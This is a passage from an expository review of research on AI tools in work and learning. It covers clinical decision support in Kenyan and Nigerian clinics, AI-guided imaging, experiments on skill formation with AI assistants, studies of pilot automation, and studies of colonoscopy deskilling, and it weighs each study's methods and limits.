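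The pattern was different for preventable admissions, which nurse practitioners raised among the less complex patients and lowered by three percentage points among those with the most dangerous diagnoses. They had no significant effect among the most complex patients. Chan and Chen suggest that the extra care for sicker patients may explain this. If so, nurse practitioners were fairly good at escalating obviously serious cases, and did most of their avoidable harm with patients who seemed manageable.

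The difference in length of stay was about half as large among clinicians who had seen many more patients with the same diagnosis, but the difference in preventable admissions was no smaller.

Nurse practitioners would be the better choice under Babbage's calculation because they cost half as much per hour as physicians. Chan and Chen estimate that sending them a quarter of the system's emergency patients would add $197 million a year in medical spending and save about $68 million in wages, if each could replace one physician. The effect on medical spending is uncertain and could be anything from a small saving to a cost of about $400 million. If nurse practitioners saw the least complex quarter of patients instead, the net loss would fall from $129 million to $29 million. These estimates also assume that a physician is available, but when none is, the alternative to a nurse practitioner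 may be a long wait.

The two professions overlap a great deal. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner would be less costly than a randomly chosen physician 38 percent of the time, counting both the visit and later preventable admissions. Differences within each profession were about three times as large as the average difference between them. Yet departments did not give their better physicians harder cases or pay them more. A hospital deciding who should handle exceptions could therefore learn more from each clinician's record than from job titles. Spending is an imperfect measure, however, and would miss an error that cost the hospital little.

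### Operators who supply the picture

Nurse practitioners make their own judgements, but in some newer arrangements the operator only has to supply a usable picture for software to assess.

The first such system to reach American clinics screened for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Abràmoff and colleagues published a trial of it in 2018. Primary care clinic staff with no experience of photographing eyes took the pictures after four hours of training. The software then determined whether the patient needed a specialist, without any specialist reviewing the images first. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes. The software detected 87.2 percent of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of those without it. It gave a result for about 96 percent of participants.

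Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. The software would refer 87 of those 100, along with about 84 healthy people, and roughly 40 more would need a specialist because their photographs were unusable. The specialist would see about 200 people instead of 1,000. The software can detect unusable photographs, so the operator needs no judgement to escalate them. Nobody would escalate the 13 people whose disease the software missed, and they would go home until their next screening. This is tolerable mainly because the disease usually develops slowly. The software also checks for only one disease, whereas a specialist examining the same eye might notice another.

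Ultrasound is harder for a novice because the picture depends on how the operator holds and tilts the probe. AI guidance tells the operator which way to move it and when the view is good enough. In a 2021 trial by Narang and colleagues, eight nurses with no experience of ultrasound used AI guidance to scan the hearts of 240 patients. Cardiologists could judge the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pump, in 98.8 percent of the scans, and the size of the right ventricle in 92.5 percent. In a 2025 study by Baloescu and colleagues, health workers who were not ultrasound experts used AI guidance to scan the lungs of 176 patients. Of their scans, 98.3 percent were good enough for diagnosis, about the same share as when experts did the scanning.

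An expert still had to read every scan in these trials. The guidance saves the expert time at the bedside but not in reading scans, so the expert is not yet fully on call. The trials measured whether the pictures were usable and did not show that patients did better. They also included too few patients to show much about hearts or lungs with unusual anatomy, where a novice would be least able to tell that the guidance had gone wrong.

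### Language models beside the clinician

Clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care. They see patients on their own after three years of study and a one-year internship. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, first tried to support them with decision trees in its record system. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from 40 percent to over 90 percent, but the trees covered only some common conditions.

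Penda then added AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o language model to check the officer's notes during the visit and show a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge but need not follow. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and, with the tool checking her work, referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The officer said she would have missed it on any other day.

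Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers. Physicians who did not know which officers had the tool read the notes from 5,666 of these visits. They found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

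At first, officers left a red warning unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits, about the same as colleagues who couldn't see the warnings. After managers coached them and showed them how they compared with their peers, the share fell to about 20 percent. During the early period, an infant with a low oxygen level died after the tool had repeatedly recommended giving oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the officer had seen the warnings. In the group without the tool, the software ran in the background, and a young adult with chest pain died after it had produced warnings that nobody could see.

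Even when the tool's last signal on treatment was green, physicians found a treatment error in about a third of the visits they rated. In three of the reported safety incidents, the tool failed to suggest anything safer. In one of these, an officer prescribed a drug unsuitable for early pregnancy.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), ran a randomised trial at Penda in 2025 to test whether the tool benefited patients. It included 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed more advanced care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. This happened to 2.2 percent of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. But the two groups were spread unevenly across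 clinics, and one clinic supplied 23 percent of the patients in the AI group and 9 percent of the rest. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the tool was associated with about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more, so the trial did not show a benefit.

Agweyu and colleagues also asked experts to review 1,000 red warnings. The experts rated 92 percent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in a fifth of these cases and ignored it in almost a quarter. The experts thought the officer's choice was justified in 28 percent. On this evidence, the tool was better at spotting possible exceptions than the officers were at deciding how to handle them.

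Safety ratings can depend heavily on who assigns them. When Penda's own staff audited 100 responses from an earlier version of the tool, they found none that were unsafe. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu and colleagues report that outside physicians later reviewed 1,469 visits from mid-2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8 percent. At that rate, a random sample of 100 responses would have only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of containing no harmful ones. The two sets of reviewers probably had different ideas of harm, or saw different kinds of response.

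Results also depend on what the raters can see. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 community health workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote plans for 660 patients, then revised them after advice from a language model. A physician then examined and treated each patient, and later judged both plans without knowing which was which. The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for more than half the patients, but the physicians found errors in 64 percent of the original plans and 63 percent of the revised ones. The largest clear improvement was a fall in missing medicines, from 38 to 36 percent of plans.

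Abaluck and colleagues also gave the written notes for 59 of these patients to academic doctors who had never met them. These doctors judged that errors fell by 16 percentage points, while the physicians who had examined the same patients found no significant change. The academics may have understood long-term risks better, particularly from high blood pressure, but they may also have been rewarding fuller notes. This makes the error reductions at Penda harder to interpret, since Korom and colleagues relied on doctors who read notes.

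Laboratory tests were the third check on the Nigerian plans. The advice led health workers to order fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, without finding more cases. The physicians missed about as many cases of anaemia as the health workers did, so they were an imperfect standard.

Health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. The model's advice was also based on the health workers' own notes. When the researchers gave it the symptoms the physician had recorded, its advice improved only a little.

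Outside the study, the health workers would have referred 77 percent of these patients to a physician. At that rate, if a referral took the physician half as long as the health worker's whole visit, one physician could support fewer than three health workers. These patients were, on the whole, harder cases than such workers are meant to treat.

Newer projects involve health workers with even less training. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda, and raters generally preferred the models' answers to those of local clinicians. The study did not involve patients. The health organisation PATH, in *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers*, describes a Rwandan trial in which a phone records the whole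 consultation and a model advises whether to refer the patient. This could help with details that a health worker hears but doesn't write down, but not with information that is missing because nobody asked for it.

Korom and colleagues think the officers at Penda were learning from the tool. The share of visits that triggered a red signal at the first check fell from 45 to 35 percent among officers who had the tool, and stayed at 45 to 50 percent among those without it. That is encouraging, but the officers may partly have learnt to write notes in a way that avoided red signals, and nobody tested how they performed once the tool was taken away.

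### How many patients it takes to see a rare harm

Suppose that a serious harm befalls 1 patient in 1,000 under ordinary care, and that a new tool doubles this to 2 in 1,000. A trial usually aims for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harm, the number of patients needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

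The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.002, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.002995 / 0.000001, or about 23,500 patients in each group and 47,000 in all.

A trial like Penda's needs more patients, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results and some patients drop out. To allow for this, Agweyu and colleagues added 50 percent more patients and assumed that 10 percent would drop out. On the same assumptions, the total rises to about 78,000 patients.

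Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2 percent to 1 percent, and 9,000 patients were enough for that. If a harm that normally affects 1 in 1,000 patients became twice as common, a group of about 4,700 patients would have roughly nine cases instead of five, a difference that often arises by chance. The trial would have detected such a doubling at most about a quarter of the time. They acknowledge that they could not rule out rare harms, and report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

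Even very large studies can be too imprecise to rule out harm. Chan and Chen studied 1.1 million visits, but the rota changed who treated the patient in only some of them. Their results do not rule out the possibility that nurse practitioners cause about one extra death in every 900 patients.

Case reviews are a cheaper way to look for harm, and reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious events in the Kenyan trial to the tool. But if a harm occurs in none of 4,693 patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,600. Reviewers can also notice bad advice more easily than missing advice. If an officer sees a green signal and stops looking, the record may contain nothing that links a resulting harm to the tool.

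Following up enough patients is harder than finding them. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, so finding 78,000 patients would take about ten weeks. The trial's researchers telephoned every patient twice, whereas Korom and colleagues relied on Penda's routine calls, which reached fewer than 40 percent. A health service that already records every death and hospital admission could run a large enough trial much more cheaply by switching the tool on for some clinicians and off for others.

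## Experiments that take the tool away

Researchers would have to see how the clinical officers in Nairobi or the customer-support agents work without their AI tools to tell whether either group learnt anything from using them.

In these experiments, researchers usually give a tool to a randomly chosen group and have another group do the same work without it. Both groups then take the same test without the tool.

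Suppose an operator gets 90 cases in 100 right with a tool and 60 without it. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, calls the difference of 30 the tool-removal cost. It measures how much the tool helps now, but it doesn't show that the tool harmed the operator's own ability, because the operator may have scored 60 before ever using it. To learn whether using the tool changed that ability, researchers need to compare the operator with similar people who did the same work without it. If those people average 75 on the unassisted test, the operator is 15 behind them, and if they average 50, the operator is 10 ahead.

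A gap like this may reflect never-skilling rather than skill decay. Only a test of people who already had the skill can detect decay. An expert at one task can be a learner at another. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) gives the example of a professional programmer who has to learn an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code).

### Programmers learning a new library

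In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio, a library that lets a Python program do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write both programs in full. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

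Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average quiz scores of 50 percent for the AI group and 67 percent for the others. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The gap was widest on debugging, which means finding out why code doesn't work. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them unaided, which probably taught them to debug. Four of them ran out of time before finishing the second program, yet their group did better on the quiz. Debugging is also what a firm would most need from people when AI writes the code, since the exceptions are the cases where the code is wrong.

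Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and found six patterns of use.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
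| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who took longest learnt least. They spent the time getting the assistant to solve problems for them. The seven who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the programmers without AI, and finished a little faster than most of the others who learnt well.

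These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Someone who asks for explanations may be more curious and might have learnt more anyway. The table therefore suggests ways to use AI without learning less, but only the two people in the last row show any hint of having learnt more.

In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. Shen and Tamkin then switched from their first recruitment website to one where they could record participants' screens. In experiments without such checks, secret AI use could hide a real difference between the groups.

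### Exercises in maths and reading

For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues recruited 1,222 adults online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar. It had been given the solutions, so they could get one by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while the others solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

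The first experiment probably overestimated the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass that check by asking the AI. The check and an attention test together removed 3 percent of the AI group and 26 percent of the other group, which therefore lost many of its weakest members.

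In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested everyone before introducing the AI and based the exclusions on those results. People who had used AI solved 71 percent of the problems and the others solved 77 percent, so the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The gap was larger in the third experiment, on reading comprehension. People who had used AI solved 76 percent of the questions and skipped 8 percent, while the others solved 89 percent and skipped 1 percent.

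How people used the AI mattered here too. In the second experiment, 61 percent of those who had it said they mostly asked it for answers, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, almost the same as people who never had AI, and those who said they didn't use it solved 89 percent. All these groups had done about equally well on the first test. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who didn't use it may have been unusually motivated.

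Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers make ordinary effort feel slow, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't learn what they can do on their own. In a firm with experts on call, operators who gave up sooner would send the experts more questions at a time when the tool was no longer answering any.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of different uses more directly. They randomly assigned nearly 1,000 school pupils to practise maths with an unrestricted chatbot that could supply answers, a version designed to guide them through the problem, or no AI. Tsipursky (2026) reports in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that the unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and the guided tutor raised them by 127 percent. In an exam without AI, pupils who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised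 without AI. Pupils who had used the guided tutor did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

A school that looked only at the practice scores would have judged both tools very successful. The guided tutor avoided the harm, but almost none of its large effect on practice carried over to the exam.

### People who did no worse

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an office task. Each received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, read several sources of information, and wrote a reply diagnosing the problem and proposing a solution. Only some had an AI assistant.

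Without AI, people with more education outscored those with less by 0.548 standard deviations, so the average person in the more educated group did better than roughly 70 percent of the less educated group. AI improved everyone's work on this task, but it helped the less educated more, and the gap fell by about three-quarters, to 0.139 standard deviations.

Cruces and colleagues then removed the assistant and asked people to explain the root cause of the problem and recall details of the case. Those who had used AI did no worse than those who hadn't. Less educated people who had used AI did slightly better than less educated people who hadn't, by 0.171 standard deviations, but still trailed the more educated AI users by 0.200.

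Heavy users of the assistant wrote good replies even when they put in little effort themselves. They did much better on the follow-up questions only if they had also kept working at the task. A manager who saw only the replies could not have told which users had kept working.

The follow-up questions were about the case people had just worked on. If the AI had told someone the cause, that person might have remembered it but been unable to diagnose the next case. Cruces and colleagues therefore treat the questions as a check on whether people had just handed the work to the AI, not as a general test of skill.

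There is some evidence that people do learn from using ordinary AI products. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, review an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay. Students who had access to AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those who didn't when both groups were tested without it, and they kept their advantage a week later. The later gains were larger among students who used AI to explain ideas than among those who had it write for them.

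In some other studies, people lost the benefit of AI when they lost the tool, but did no worse than before they had it. Shen and Tamkin cite a study by Wu and colleagues of everyday writing tasks, such as drafting welcome emails and performance reviews, in which AI improved people's work while they used it but not afterwards. Wiles and colleagues compared AI to an exoskeleton after finding that it let non-technical consultants do data science, but only while they had it. That dependence may be acceptable to a firm that never needs those consultants to work alone.

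### When the tool breaks down at work

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) could test the customer-support agents without arranging an experiment, because the agents' AI assistant sometimes stopped working while customers kept writing in. Riva and colleagues report that the agents kept part of their productivity gain during these outages. If the agents had merely been pasting the assistant's suggestions, their work should have slowed to its old pace.

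This supports the view that some agents had learnt from the assistant. Its suggestions drew on the conversations of the best agents, and Tsipursky notes that less experienced agents had begun to communicate more like them. The assistant had codified some of the best agents' tacit knowledge and passed it on. At least some agents therefore became more skilled even though their jobs came to need less skill.

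Outages are a more realistic test than a quiz, because the agents had real customers and no warning that anyone would study how they coped. But the outages were not randomly assigned, and these agents may have improved partly through ordinary experience. Problems solved per hour also mostly measures performance on routine cases. An agent who had learnt to answer common questions quickly could still be unable to answer an unusual one.

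Other firms could use their own outages in the same way. Riva and colleagues propose testing which teams do worse when the tool fails, those that have kept practising and documenting the work or those that have let the tool replace both.

### Skills that people already had

Few experiments have tested people on a skill they had practised for years before they got an AI tool. In one that did, the economist David Autor and six Google employees studied 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. They gave two-thirds of the lawyers an AI drafting assistant and had the rest work without it for three months. *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the assistant improved the quality of test drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90 days.

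Everyone then corrected a flawed patent application without AI. In this task, lawyers look for mistakes such as a needless "must" or "essential", which can narrow what a patent protects. Park's Korean summary of the trial, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), reports that among lawyers with at least seven years in practice, those who had used AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, although they had gained more than the seniors on the drafts written with AI. In Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, Autor and a co-author add that the juniors had more strong results and more weak ones.

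Autor concluded that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*. The evidence for the second half of that is thin. Only 24 junior lawyers took the unassisted test, 17 who had used AI and 7 who had not. With groups that small, the standard error of the difference between them is roughly

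√(1/17 + 1/7) = 0.45 standard deviations.

The trial could therefore easily have missed a gain or loss among juniors as large as the gain among seniors. Google also paid for the study and supplied the tool.

The senior lawyers' improvement is evidence against rapid skill decay, at least for reviewing. Lawyers who work with a drafting tool spend a lot of time checking drafts, so the tool may have given them extra practice at what the final test measured. The group with the tool could also use it in both drafting tests, so the trial does not show whether they could still write a good patent without it.

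Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 of them fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' skills at scanning the instruments and flying by hand were mostly intact, even if they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with the reasoning that the automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or deciding on the next navigational step. They also had difficulty recognising failed instruments, a problem like the one the crew of Air France 447 faced in 2009. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these mental tasks. Trattner cites the study for the same contrast between physical and cognitive skills.

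Hand control can also suffer. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience. The two studies are compatible if pilots can become less precise and still fly acceptably. Together they suggest that both kinds of skill eventually fade without practice.

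Neither study randomly assigned pilots to years with or without automation, and neither measured how well the same pilots had flown when newly trained. Some pilots may always have been weak at navigating without a map. The tests show which skills these pilots lacked, and the pattern fits Bainbridge's argument, but the tests can't show how much skill each pilot had lost.

### Why the results differ

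Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from how people used the tool. Those who asked for explanations or hints generally did about as well afterwards as people without AI, while those who asked for answers did worse. In most of the studies, this difference may only reflect keener people asking better questions. Bastani and colleagues provide the best evidence that keenness isn't the whole explanation, because they chose at random which pupils got the tutor that made them do more of the work.

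The tests also measured different things. Reading a good answer can teach someone what to write to an angry customer, or what caused a business problem. It may teach much less about how to find an error in a program, which takes practice at searching. A firm that wants operators to handle more routine cases could reasonably rely on them learning from good answers, but it would be unwise to assume that they were becoming experts.

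Pay may explain part of the difference between Cruces and colleagues' results and Liu and colleagues'. The Argentine participants could earn more by doing well on the follow-up questions. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people had no financial reason to keep trying once the AI was gone, so some of the fall in scores may reflect lower effort rather than lower ability. A nurse or pilot in an emergency would presumably try harder, but would still lack any knowledge they had never acquired.

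The effect of experience differs between studies. Senior lawyers gained from AI where juniors apparently didn't, but in Argentina less educated people kept more of the benefit than more educated people. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers without AI scored higher than those with it at every level of coding experience. Even long experience did not protect the programmers who used AI when the library was new to them, which suggests that the effect depends on how well someone already knows the particular task.

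The experiments were too short to show the kind of skill decay that Bainbridge feared, since adults don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes. People without AI had just done a dozen practice problems, and those who asked for answers had done fewer. Liu and colleagues tested people only once, immediately after removing the AI, and acknowledge that they don't know how long the effect lasts. It might disappear after an hour's practice or grow with daily use.

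Studies with longer delays have mixed results. Contractor and Reyes found that students still benefited a week later, while Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Barcaui in which undergraduates who used AI for coursework did worse on a later test of what they remembered. Strömberg and colleagues, whose work Trattner describes, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months. After pupils took up AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. But pupils chose when to start using AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. And because pupils are still learning, lower scores may mean they learnt less, not that they lost skills they had.

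The longest of these randomised trials with experienced workers lasted three months. Longer-term evidence comes from comparisons like those between pilots, or from measuring the same doctors before and after AI arrived, as researchers have done in colonoscopy.

These tests also make an exception easier to recognize than it often is at work. When the sidebar disappears, everybody knows that they have to think for themselves, but a tool that fails at work may stay on the screen and give a wrong answer. Tsipursky describes an experiment with 758 knowledge workers. Those with AI did better on tasks within its abilities, but were less likely than those without it to solve a problem that researchers had chosen because the AI would get it wrong. The workers with AI hadn't necessarily lost any skill. Because they still had the tool, they would have had to notice that this problem needed their own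 judgement.

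## Studies of colonoscopy before and after AI

Doctors have recorded their colonoscopy findings for many years, and clinics know when they introduced AI. Researchers can therefore compare experienced doctors' work without AI before and after they got used to it, over months or years rather than the minutes that many learning experiments last.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly pulling it back. The doctor looks for polyps, which are growths on the lining, and especially for adenomas, a kind of polyp that can turn into cancer. Doctors miss 20 to 26 percent of adenomas in routine practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*. Detection software analyses the live video and marks anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor still steers the camera and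 decides what to remove, and the software can't mark a polyp hidden behind a fold.

The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer. But a patient with one tiny adenoma counts the same as a patient with five large ones, so software can raise the rate by finding tiny ones. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the rate was 44.7 percent with software and 36.7 percent without. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* points out that no randomised trial has yet shown that the software prevents cancers or deaths.

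### The fall in Poland

Four Polish centres began using detection software in late 2021. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average. They found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648).

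The odds of finding an adenoma are the number of colonoscopies that found one divided by the number that did not. These odds fell from 226/569, or 0.40, to 145/503, or 0.29, which gives an odds ratio of 0.73. Adjusting for differences between patients and between doctors gave an odds ratio of 0.69, with a plausible range from 0.53 to 0.89.

This was an observational study, although people sometimes describe it as a randomised trial of deskilling. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial of the software, which switched on automatically on some dates and off on others, so chance decided whether a patient in the later period had AI. But the 6-point fall comes from comparing patients seen before and after the software arrived, and patients were not randomly assigned to those periods. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who worked through the same winter without ever getting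 the software.

The doctors kept using AI on alternate sets of days throughout, but some accounts wrongly suggest that they lost access to it. Fortune (2025) wrote that they did worse after having the tools "taken away", and even the researchers later wrote of AI being "withdrawn".

Other things changed that winter. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the doctors may have been tired or hurried. Budzyń and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no record of withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the colonoscope.

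The patients also differed between the two periods. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The adjustment for age only separated patients under 60 from the rest, so it treated a 40-year-old and a 59-year-old the same. For more than a third of the patients, nobody had recorded why they needed the examination.

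When the software was on, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients (186 of 734), which is also below the 28.4 percent they found before they had any software. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been rushed, either of which would have lowered the rate with and without AI. Or the doctors may have come to search so much less carefully that the software couldn't make up for it. The study can't show which explanation is right, though the changes in patients and workload are on record and nobody observed how the doctors searched.

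Budzyń and colleagues instead conclude from the same figures that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, those trials may have compared AI with doctors whose skills it had already weakened. Zhou replies that one would have to check whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI before.

Much of the fall came from the five women among the doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5 percent to 22.4 percent, while the fourteen men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall figure would have fallen only to 26.4 percent. There is no obvious reason why AI should affect women more. The women had started with a much higher rate than the men, and an unusually high rate over three months is often followed by a more ordinary one.

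Margondai, Rader and colleagues (*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026) add that other measures did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it looks. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, proportionally about as much as the detection rate, though the estimate was less precise. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but they are so uncommon that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

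### Lost skill or changed habits

Osmani also doubted that doctors with such long experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. An experiment by Troya and colleagues gives some evidence of how this could happen, since doctors' eyes travelled less far across the screen when detection software was on. Doctors who have got used to waiting for the software to mark the screen may search less actively when it is off. A reminder might correct that habit, while a lost skill would take practice to regain.

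In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called the change "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors may spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on exposing the whole lining and judging what they find. They think this is harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the software is absent or wrong, for example by scheduling practice with it off. The idea is reasonable, but the doctors found less with the software than they used to find without it. One would expect them to have found more if they had put the saved effort to good use.

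In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried about trainees, who might never learn to search systematically. They also pointed to sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are easy to miss and can become cancerous. The Polish study's detection rate did not include them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed in their reply that any deskilling could be worse for such lesions, and said their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

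### No decline in Japan or Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre for three years. The centre had installed AI software in half of its examination rooms, so the same doctors kept working both with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar ones examined without it. They grouped the doctors by whether they had found adenomas in at least 25 percent of patients before the software arrived, and tracked each group with a cumulative sum, a running total that shows whether results are drifting up or down. In the examinations without AI, the doctors who had met the 25 percent threshold improved over time, and the others showed no significant change.

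An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring, though it noted that developers of the software were on the research team. The editorial also wrongly stated that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, but that study included none. Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

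Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed that doctors in the Japanese data had found cancers at more than double the rate in patients examined without AI. They suggested that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers reported 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. If the groups were the same size, a split that uneven would arise by chance about one time in 25. The researchers also reported nearly equal numbers of high-grade adenomas, 79 without AI and 72 with it.

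The cancers averaged two centimetres across, so doctors would probably have seen them with or without AI. The researchers therefore think the patients examined without AI had more cancer. That is plausible, but it would mean the matching failed to make the two groups alike.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian study that did take the software away. Thirteen doctors at three clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, always in the same order: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Six of the doctors were experienced, having already performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies each. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp that the doctor judged to be 5 millimetres or larger, because this measure needs no laboratory result.

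| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors did about as well after AI as before, with an odds ratio of 0.93 and a plausible range from 0.76 to 1.12. Three of them found more than before and three found less. The less experienced doctors improved while they had the software, but showed no sign of lasting learning once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for which doctor did each examination (odds ratio 1.03). In the table, they seem to have kept part of the gain, but three of those with the lowest rates did very few examinations in the last phase, which raised the average.

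### How much the studies disagree

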